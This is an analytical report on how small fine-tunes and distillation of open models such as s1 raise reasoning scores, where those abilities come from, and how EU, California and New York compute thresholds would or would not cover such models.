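Fine-tuning on 1,000 of R1's traces takes the model from getting most medium problems wrong to getting most of them right. On hard problems, the gains shrink as the data grows. Accuracy was 28% with 1,000 examples and 52% with 10,000, and a public model that other researchers had trained on about a million reached 65%. None of the increases in SFT data tested made a real difference on the extremely hard problems.

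The levels are partly circular, because Sun and colleagues defined "medium" as the problems that small fine-tunes usually solve. But an evaluator can still use the hard level to separate models with similar overall scores.

They also show that the hard problems are hard for these models because every step has to be right, so small error rates add up quickly. One geometry problem has four steps, on which s1.1 succeeded 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. Multiplying those rates predicts a 33% success rate on the whole problem, and the model's actual rate was 37.5%.

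The fine-tuned models do much better when given repeated attempts. s1 solved 63% of the problems at least once in eight tries. Sun and colleagues argue that small fine-tunes can potentially solve as many problems as R1, because one set of models trained on 1,000 geometry traces solved 90% at least once, the same as R1. The comparison favors the small models, which had 32 attempts between them while R1 had eight. Average accuracy is the more useful measure for someone who needs a reliable assistant, but the share solved at least once matters more if the concern is a user who can check the answers and try again.

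### The gap in science

s1's weakness on GPQA is harder to explain away than its AIME score. Fine-tuning and budget forcing together raised it from 49.0% to 59.6%, and the R1 distillation, with 800 times the data, reached only 62.1%. That difference is smaller than the standard error on either score. On the AIME, the same increase in data came with an extra 16 points.

One possible reason is that longer reasoning helps a model work something out but can't supply a fact it never learned. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without access to outside sources and varied how long they reasoned. For most of the models, reasoning longer did not consistently improve accuracy, and it often led to more false answers. On one test, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers rose by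 more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. For gpt-oss-20b, another OpenAI model, 95% of the new errors on that test were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less.

Zhao and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that further computation by a fixed model can't add information about an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could derive from the question. The computation only rearranges what the model's weights already hold.

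This is only a plausible account of the gap, because GPQA questions mix recall with calculation, and Zhao and colleagues tested neither GPQA nor s1. They also note that some reasoning can still work better than none. An evaluator worried about help with biology or chemistry should test those subjects directly, because an AIME score is a poor guide to either.

### What s1 matched, and where small open models are now

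s1 came out more than four months after o1-preview, which was released in September 2024, and just after DeepSeek reported a score of 79.8% on the AIME for R1. So s1 had roughly caught up with a model that was already well behind the best, and any claim of parity should say when the comparison model was released.

The test is also out of date. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model than the one s1 started from, scores 93.3% on the 2024 AIME before anyone fine-tunes it, so fine-tuning could add at most two correct answers.

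Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Nguyen and Trinh (2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*) entered small open models in a version of the test that must run offline on four modest GPUs within twelve hours. Their score with Qwen3.8-27B on 120 hidden tasks rose from 26.81 to 44.03. Leading closed models reportedly score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, without that hardware limit.

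Most of the rise came from changes to how Nguyen and Trinh ran the model. They rationed its reasoning so that every puzzle got a long first attempt, and after each answer they had it write a short program that they could check against the example grids. Their fine-tuning resembled s1's, with 1,036 reasoning traces and about 7 hours of training. The traces were the model's own, filtered to keep those that reached the right answer. The fine-tuned model's first run on the hidden tasks scored only 28.19, barely above where it began.

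In a matched test on 172 public puzzles, with one attempt at each, the fine-tuned model solved 63 and the original solved 57, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two tied even on the 90 puzzles whose solutions were in the fine-tuning data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had measured the original model at 42.36 without the time limit.

A headline of "26.81 to 44.03 after fine-tuning on 1,036 examples" would have been accurate but badly misleading. Running the original model through the same procedure as the fine-tuned one guards against this. Someone with downloaded weights can also gain a lot without training anything. Nguyen and Trinh's best score, 56.67, came from a larger Qwen model that they never fine-tuned.

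### Whether it carries over to long tasks

Most of the worrying uses of AI involve long tasks. In an agentic task, a model operates a computer over many turns, typing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A training example for such a task is a trajectory, a record of one whole session.

Small fine-tunes can help here too. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 trajectories produced by a DeepSeek model. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. The lower figure comes from Alibaba's own documentation, so version 2.1 of the test gives a better comparison. On that version, the score rose from 46.8% to 60.7%. With 89 tasks, the standard error on each score is about 5 points. Two other Qwen models improved by similar amounts, so the gains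 are unlikely to be due to chance, although the developers were testing their own method.

Zou and colleagues used 144 GPUs and made three passes over the data, with trajectories of up to 262,144 tokens. If every trajectory had been that long, the formula in the previous section would give about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 250 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $500 at $2 an hour. The formula leaves out some of the extra computation that very long texts require. The data probably cost more. The team had AI agents research, build, attempt and rebuild 1,535 separate task environments, and a newcomer would have to repeat that work or wait for someone to publish it.

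Other developers still use far more examples. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning on about 430,000 trajectories. But the number of examples is a poor predictor of the result. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, a version of the same Qwen3.5-27B that another team had trained on 327,200 trajectories scored 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The choice of starting model seems to matter more. The best fine-tune of the older Qwen3-32B in that comparison scored 33.4%, below the 41.6% that Qwen3.5-27B scores without fine-tuning. Weaker models can improve several times over and still be of little use. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on terminal tasks raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 1.2% to 5.2% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 5.8% to 13.0%.

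There is little evidence about much longer tasks. Zou and colleagues' trajectories average 53 turns. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 frontier agents on 46 tasks, and the average run took 239 turns and 9.8 million tokens. An agent that got each turn right 99% of the time and could never undo a mistake would finish a 53-turn task 59% of the time and a 239-turn task 9% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own errors, and the training may help teach them to do so. In one 12-hour research task, the original Qwen model stopped after 12 minutes, while the fine-tuned one kept testing and revising and finished with a hidden score 27% higher. That is a single example, chosen by the developers. To find out whether a cheap fine-tune can do a week's work, evaluators will have to test it on week-long tasks.

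## Tracing the ability to the base model, the teacher or the fine-tune

The s1 fine-tune raised Qwen's AIME score by more than 20 points. Qwen may already have had the ability, from pretraining or from Alibaba's own post-training, or it may have learned it from Gemini's traces. Training may also create abilities that neither model had, as some researchers claim happens in large RL runs.

Where the ability comes from affects which rules are worth having. If a model that anyone can download already has the ability, restricting post-training achieves little, because many different fine-tunes could bring it out. If the teacher supplies the ability, access to the teacher's outputs matters. If the ability requires a large RL run, governments may be able to regulate those runs, since they need a lot of computing. The sources can also overlap. For example, a student that copies Gemini inherits some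 of the results of Google's training.

### The elicitation hypothesis

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that Qwen's trillions of tokens of pretraining text included large amounts of reasoning, and that their fine-tune "just activates" an ability to reason that the model already had. They compare this to an earlier finding that 1,000 examples can be enough to make a model follow users' preferences.

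In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger version of the claim. They fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and it scored 57.1% on the 2024 AIME. They argue that a few examples are enough if the model learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining and the examples show clearly how to use it. On this view, the number of examples needed depends on how much the model already knows, and a harder task doesn't necessarily need more. They also suggest that any sophisticated reasoning ability could be activated this way, which is a broad conclusion to draw from exam questions.

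Some of their results are hard to explain without elicitation. The training problems were all mathematics and none were in Chinese, yet the model's score on GPQA's science questions rose from 48.0% to 66.7%, and its score on Chinese graduate-school entrance exams rose from 48.2% to 73.4%. The examples can't have taught it much chemistry or Chinese, so it must have been making better use of what it knew. (s1 gained only about 10 points on GPQA, so the size of this effect varies.)

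But LIMO had teachers too, since Ye and colleagues took its solutions from human experts, DeepSeek-R1, one of R1's distillations and Qwen itself. They chose the 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions, partly by checking which ones R1 often failed. When they trained models on better and worse solutions to the same 500 problems, the best solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than the worst. So the examples matter, even if they mostly show the model how to use knowledge it already has.

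### Changing the starting model

One way to separate the starting model's contribution is to keep the examples the same and change the model. Ye and colleagues repeated their fine-tune on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same size and architecture but weaker pretraining data, especially for mathematics and code. Scores are in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, after fine-tuning | 10.0 | 60.4 |
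| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 94.8 |

The older model did worse after the fine-tune than the newer one did before it, so the 817 examples can't have supplied most of the ability by themselves. Ye and colleagues don't give the older model's original scores, so its gain is unknown. The two models also differ in more than pretraining, since Alibaba gave Qwen2.5 extensive SFT and RL. The experiment is good evidence that the starting model matters, but it can't show which stage of its training was responsible.

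A much bigger dataset doesn't necessarily make up for a weak starting model. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two 12-billion-parameter base models on 242,000 mathematics problems, using traces from either R1 or gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They gave each model eight attempts at every problem in the 2025 AIME. Mistral-Nemo, which came out before reasoning models existed, solved 23.3% of the problems at least once after training on R1's traces and 30.0% after training on gpt-oss's. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano solved 83.3% with either teacher. All four versions scored above 96% on GSM8K, a test of simple word problems, so an evaluator who used only that test would have missed the difference.

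However, Nvidia had already included R1 traces in Nemotron's mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a developer continues training the model on more carefully chosen data. When Shmidman and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron on R1's traces, its prediction error started very low and hardly changed, because it had already learned to write like R1.

Mid-training makes it harder to tell what a base model can do by itself. Nemotron's lead could be evidence that the starting model matters, or that the teacher matters and the teaching happened earlier, during mid-training. It could also reflect other differences between the two models. An assessor who hears that a fine-tune "only elicited" a base model's existing abilities should ask whether the base model's developer had already trained it on reasoning traces.

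### Sampling the starting model many times

A model may have an ability that it rarely shows. To look for one, researchers use pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. Making exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they make a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate:

*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)*

Here *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56 ÷ 252, or about 78%. Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a test.

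Pass@1 and pass@*k* can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of its attempts and another on 2%. RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But the base model would almost certainly solve both problems within 256 attempts, while the RL model could solve only the first. Average pass@256 therefore falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

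Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with RL on 2,000 problems from a mathematics olympiad collection and tested it on 821 others. After 450 steps, pass@1 had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. With up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 problems. A version that another team had trained with RL solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model find correct solutions more often but doesn't let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

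The evidence that RL didn't widen the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that it narrowed that range. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. A clear drop appeared only in a longer run. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary RL on five models and found that pass@256 changed by an average of −0.5 points.

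Cai and colleagues attribute this to the problems that a model fails on every attempt. The model has the most to learn from these problems but, as with R1-Zero, gets no signal from them.

At high values of *k*, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. For an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working, and read its solutions to the hardest ones that remained. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one valid solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Guessing probably doesn't explain the main result, though six problems is a very small sample.

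Pass@*k* also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. Muennighoff and colleagues ran s1's starting model 64 times on each problem and took its most common answer, but it still scored below s1. This doesn't prove that s1 had learned something new, because a correct answer that appears 5 times in 64 counts as a success for pass@64 but probably won't be the most common.

### Copying a teacher compared with direct RL

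Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek found that training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on R1's outputs worked considerably better than running RL on it directly. Average scores alone can't show whether the distilled model had gained new abilities or become more reliable at using its old ones.

To study this, Yue and colleagues measured pass@*k* on 7-billion-parameter models. The distilled model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, scored well above its base model with both few and many attempts. They conclude that distillation, unlike the RL they tested, can teach a model new ways to reason.

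This result may not apply to s1, because its 1,000 examples mostly demonstrate how to work through a problem, while DeepSeek's 800,000 or so could teach a lot of mathematics. If Yue and colleagues are right about RL, R1 was mainly drawing on what its much larger base model had learned in pretraining, and distillation would move some of that ability into a small base model.

The teacher matters even with only 1,000 examples. In Sun and colleagues' re-run, s1.1 was trained on R1's traces instead of Gemini's and scored about 20 points higher than s1. Both started from the same Qwen model, so the new traces are the likely cause. They may have contained better mathematics, or they may have trained Qwen to make better use of the mathematics it had already learned.

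Cai and colleagues found that a small amount of teaching can also change what RL achieves. They sampled a model 256 times per problem to find which problems it could barely solve and which it couldn't solve at all. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that boundary, ran RL, and repeated the process twice. Average pass@256 across the five models rose 9.8 points from its starting value, while ordinary RL produced no gain.

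The developers were testing their own method, and two of their three tests have only 30 problems each. The teacher's solutions may also have brought out abilities that hadn't appeared in 256 attempts. Pass@256 measures what a model does with one prompt and one set of sampling settings, so a model could score zero and still have the ability. Either way, someone who wants to improve a model with RL may need only a few dozen examples from a teacher to get much further.

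### Training on a model's own traces

If a fine-tune only brings out what a model already knows, the model's own traces might work as well as a teacher's. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, tested this on a small Qwen reasoning model, using 1,000 of s1's questions. Trained on its own traces, the model scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on HMMT, another 2025 mathematics competition. Trained on R1's traces, it scored 43.3% and 26.7%. Fan and colleagues argue that a stronger model's style can differ so much from the student's that the student has to learn the style and new skills at once.

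This is weak evidence for elicitation. The model could already reason, and both fine-tunes lowered its AIME score from 73.3%. The fine-tuning was meant to shorten its reasoning, and the self-generated traces had been edited for that purpose. The scores are also very noisy. Each corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which suggests that the model attempted each problem only once. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts, the version trained on its own traces scored 32.7% on HMMT, about 20 points lower than in this comparison.

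Other results in the same paper, however, favor R1's traces. On a 32-billion-parameter model, they led to 64.8% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 51.0% for the shortened self-generated ones. DeepSeek had originally distilled that model from R1, so it had already been trained on R1's style. Nguyen and Trinh's fine-tune on 1,036 self-generated traces didn't produce a measurable gain either.

Before the training, Fan and colleagues gave an ordinary instruction-following model the opening of a reasoning model's trace and let it finish the problem. The model could solve 36% to 50% of the problems without help, depending on the exam, and another 23% to 33% with a short opening. This fits the elicitation hypothesis, because the model often needed only a little help. But an opening can contain the one idea that makes a problem easy, in which case the reasoning model did the difficult part.

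R1-Zero is much stronger evidence that a model can improve without a teacher, since its large gain on the AIME came from RL on its own attempts. That training took far more computing than s1's fine-tune, so a developer without access to a good teacher may still succeed, but would have to spend much more.

### The case that RL can create new abilities

Yue and colleagues tested fairly small RL runs and say larger ones might give a different result. Their main experiment lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Cai and colleagues cite research in which longer, carefully controlled RL expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

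Training curves provide some support for this. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes runs in which a model made almost no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly. This happened with models from two families, on artificial programming puzzles and on code that simulates bouncing balls. The paper interprets the jumps as the discovery of new strategies. In one case, further training eventually made performance collapse.

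A sudden jump could also come from a very rare ability. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, 256 attempts have about a 0.3% chance of including a success. A long RL run makes far more attempts than that, and R1-Zero made more than five million across all its questions. Once a run finds a few successes, it can make them more common, and the curve will look like a long plateau followed by a jump. For the same reason, a claim that a base model fails "at any sampling budget" can only mean that it failed at every budget tested.

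The stronger case for new abilities comes from combining skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, models could solve games with more numbers than they had practised on, including games whose solutions had tree shapes they had never seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with some lopsided ones. Park and colleagues argue that pass@*k* misses this progress because it counts correct answers regardless of how the model reached them.

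*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect on mathematics problems chained so that each answer is needed for the next problem. Training on chains of two improved performance on chains of three. On chains of three, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3% after ordinary RL and 69.4% after RL that included chains of two. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% and 78.4%. But the models trained with ordinary RL could already solve many of the longer chains, so part or all of the gain could come from solving them more reliably.

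Other experiments found much less. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models trained with RL on pairs of separate mathematical skills. The models often reached more than 69% accuracy on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both together. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

*Select and Improve* (2026) may explain why the results differ. Its experiments used chains of small algebra problems and varied the SFT data used before RL. When the SFT data included some two-part chains, RL on chains of three to five parts produced large improvements. When it included none, the same RL produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

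RL seems able to extend a way of combining skills well beyond the examples that introduced it, but it often seems to need some examples to start from. Those can come from pretraining, mid-training or SFT, so an ability that first appears after RL may still depend on all of these stages. *Select and Improve* separates the effects of SFT and RL in an artificial setting. Doing the same for a commercial model would mean repeating the expensive training stages with different data, which nobody can do with the weights alone.

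### What an assessor can conclude

For short mathematics problems, most of the ability in a model like s1 probably came from its starting model. The teacher affected how much of that ability the fine-tune brought out, and a dataset hundreds of times larger than s1's may also have taught new mathematics. An assessor can check this for a given model by running its starting model a few hundred times on each problem and reading some of the successful solutions. If the starting model already solves nearly every problem the fine-tuned model can, then publishing the starting model has already made the ability available, and keeping the fine-tuning method secret will achieve little. If the fine-tuned model solves many problems that the starting model never does, the assessor should then look at the teacher's traces and at any RL.

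For long tasks, the difference between bringing out an ability and creating one matters much less. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 10% of the time would finish once in 10²⁰ attempts, so sampling would almost certainly never reveal the ability. If RL raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will finish about 12% of the time. RL has taught it no new step, but it can now do a task that was impossible in practice.

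Repeated attempts are also less useful outside mathematics. Someone with an answer key can throw away 255 wrong answers without consequence, but someone attacking a computer network may get caught on the first failure. Yue and colleagues studied only problems that a model answers in a single response. They suggest that RL in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again might produce new abilities, and their experiments can't rule this out, so a regulator shouldn't use their result to exempt RL on long tasks from oversight. An evaluator should run the model on whole tasks before and after the RL, with the same tools and time limits.

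## Testing compute-based rules against a cheap fine-tune

The main compute thresholds in the EU and the United States would not catch Qwen2.5-32B, although a rule aimed at large pretraining runs ought to, because most of s1's mathematical ability probably came from that model. Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk and 3.5% of the amount at which California's frontier AI law applies. Fine-tuning it into s1 added about 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, too little to change either comparison.

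Alibaba and the s1 team published their models before any of these rules applied, so this section covers how the rules would apply to the same project today.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and heavier ones on providers of models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Qwen2.5-32B took 35 times that much compute to train, so Alibaba would have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It would not have to meet the Act's documentation requirements, because it released the weights under a standard open-source licence.

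None of that involves testing for dangerous abilities. The Act requires such testing only for models in the systemic-risk tier, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total belongs there. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model doesn't belong in the tier.

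The Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. But the model must have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the Commission doesn't treat this as a fixed level. s1 only roughly matched an older model, so it would have been a poor candidate. A cheap model could match last year's covered models and still fall outside the definition. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, also expected the 10²⁵ figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with limited staff needs some way to choose which models to examine.

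For people who modify someone else's model, the Commission has a separate rule. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For s1 the limit would be:

*3.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

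The s1 fine-tune used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute limit. Reaching the limit would have taken more than 800,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $1.6 million at $2 an hour.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The s1 team's compute would have been about 1/3,000 of the lower limit.

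The Commission chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same dataset takes more compute, so a fixed number would have treated people who modify large and small models differently. The ratio is a reasonable measure of how much someone trained a model, but a poor measure of how much the training changed it. s1's gain on the AIME looks like a significant change in capability by any ordinary reading. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a regulator could argue that a tiny fine-tune had made its developer a provider.

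Winning that argument would change little in s1's case, because a new provider's duties cover only the modification. The s1 team would mostly have had to describe its 1,000 examples. A new provider must evaluate risks only if the original model was already in the systemic-risk tier.

Much larger projects would also stay under the one-third limit. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, and the company reported about 2.7 million for pretraining the base model. If an outside company had done the same post-training on the published base model, it would have used 5% to 6% of the original compute. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

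If anyone is responsible for smaller modifications, it is therefore the original provider. A provider in the systemic-risk tier must keep assessing its model for as long as the model is in use. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications. This suggests the Commission expects providers to foresee the effects of smaller ones, such as a fine-tune on 1,000 examples.

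### California, New York and other states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total for s1 is 3.50001 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the law would not cover Alibaba or the s1 team for this model.

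Suppose someone spends $20 fine-tuning a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The result is still a frontier model, because the original training counts along with the fine-tuning and the total exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. But the Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer has used or intends to use, so the fine-tuner would not be covered, while the original developer still would be. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* describes as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates.

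The law's stated purpose is broader than its coverage. *California's SB 53*, an explanation from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the catastrophic risks that the law addresses, including contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people and giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could do these things. The legislators acknowledged this in the bill's text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

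New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of at least $100 million. It also covered models distilled from one of these, if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. s1's known training runs cost a tiny fraction of that, so it makes no difference to s1 whether the distillation clause survived later amendments. It could matter a great deal to a company that spends millions copying a frontier model.

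The same approach works for other state measures, such as Illinois's SB 315. A measure would cover Qwen2.5-32B only if its threshold were below about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would cover s1 in its own right only if it had a rule for modified or distilled models and that rule set almost no minimum cost.

| Rule | Limit | Alibaba, for Qwen2.5-32B | The s1 team |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP; for a modifier, a third of the original compute | Covered, with open-source exemptions | Not covered |
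| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Not covered unless designated | Not covered unless designated |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; distillation above $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |

The fine-tune's low cost explains only the entries in the last column. The heavier rules don't apply to Alibaba because training a useful base model no longer takes enough compute to cross their thresholds.

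All of these rules also depend on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check developers' compute figures. Anyone can roughly check s1's compute because both teams published the necessary details. A regulator would have no such details to check for a private fine-tune on 16 rented chips.

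### How much capability a threshold can miss

Critics of compute thresholds needed a way to express a cheap improvement in the same units as the thresholds. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its score with the improvement added. Then estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to get the same score:

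*compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C*

One example from Davidson and colleagues is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the pretraining compute. Toolformer then outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so the fine-tuning improved scores on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The 20-fold figure is a minimum because they compared Toolformer with an existing model and didn't look for the model size that would have matched its scores.

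Most of the improvements they studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They put the gain at about 10 for a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's detailed explanations, which is the closest of their cases to s1.

If s1's fine-tune had a gain of 5, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B would do competition mathematics as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. A gain of 20 would raise that figure to 7 × 10²⁵, still below California's threshold. These gains are illustrative because nobody has measured s1's. Measuring it would require much larger models from the same family without reasoning training, but the largest open-weight Qwen2.5 model was trained with only about twice the compute of the 32B model.

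A compute-equivalent gain applies only to the test used to measure it. More pretraining usually improves a model on most kinds of task, while giving it a calculator improves only its arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's instruction tuning of GPT-3 produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold for following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. They ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. s1's gain in science would be smaller than its gain in mathematics.

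Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, look at the problem from the side of a developer who wants to stay below a threshold. They describe four ways to do it:

- **Fine-tuning.** A developer trains a model to just below the threshold and then improves it with further training that may not count.
- **Model reuse.** A developer distils an existing model, or uses it to guide a new model's training. They estimate that this can save up to about ten times the compute.
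- **Model expansion.** A developer enlarges a trained model and continues from there, which saves between 20% and 76%.
- **Extra inference.** A developer spends more compute each time the model answers. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can replace about 100 times as much training compute.

s1 combines three of these, since the team fine-tuned an existing model on another model's traces and then made it reason for longer. Nobody was trying to evade a rule. The techniques are ordinary research practice, and they would undermine a threshold even if every developer acted in good faith.

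Their proposal for fine-tuning shows how hard it is to choose a cutoff. They report a statistically significant gain in general performance, about 2%, once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original training compute, so they recommend counting fine-tuning compute above 15%. s1 used about 0.0003% of its base model's training compute and gained more than 20 points on the AIME. Both findings can be right, because a large change in one ability may barely affect an average over many. But a regulator who worries about one ability, such as help with cyberattacks, shouldn't rely on a cutoff based on the average.

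Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, thinks that extra inference threatens the whole approach of compute-based rules. His rule of thumb is that each order of magnitude of extra inference is equivalent to about 0.7 orders of magnitude of extra pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could then perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much compute per answer. By the same rule, Qwen2.5-32B would need about 120 times its usual compute per answer to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about 4.5 times to match one trained with 10²⁵, and a reasoning trace is easily 4.5 times as long as a direct answer.

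Ord acknowledges that the rule of thumb has limits. Many techniques stop helping after a while, however much compute they use. Budget forcing, for example, gained s1 only two more AIME problems. Heavy inference also costs money every time someone uses the model, which Ord points out makes open weights less attractive to users, including dangerous users.

More recently, Prateek Puri of the research institute RAND analyzed benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models in *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026). Puri found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. The best model in the data averaged only 52%, so the finding describes models well behind the frontier. Puri also warns that some developers may have trained their models to do well on these tests.

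The tenfold figure is also for parameters, not training compute. Developers can train a small model on far more text, and training a model with a tenth of the parameters on ten times the tokens takes the same number of operations. The trend lets people run capable models on cheaper hardware, but it doesn't mean that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations has become ten times weaker.

### The case for keeping thresholds anyway

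Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as a first filter. They argue that crossing a threshold should make a developer notify the government and test its model, and that the test results should then determine what safeguards the model needs. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. But a developer can calculate compute before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be measured. A cloud company can check it without seeing trade secrets, and small developers rarely have enough of it to trigger the rules.

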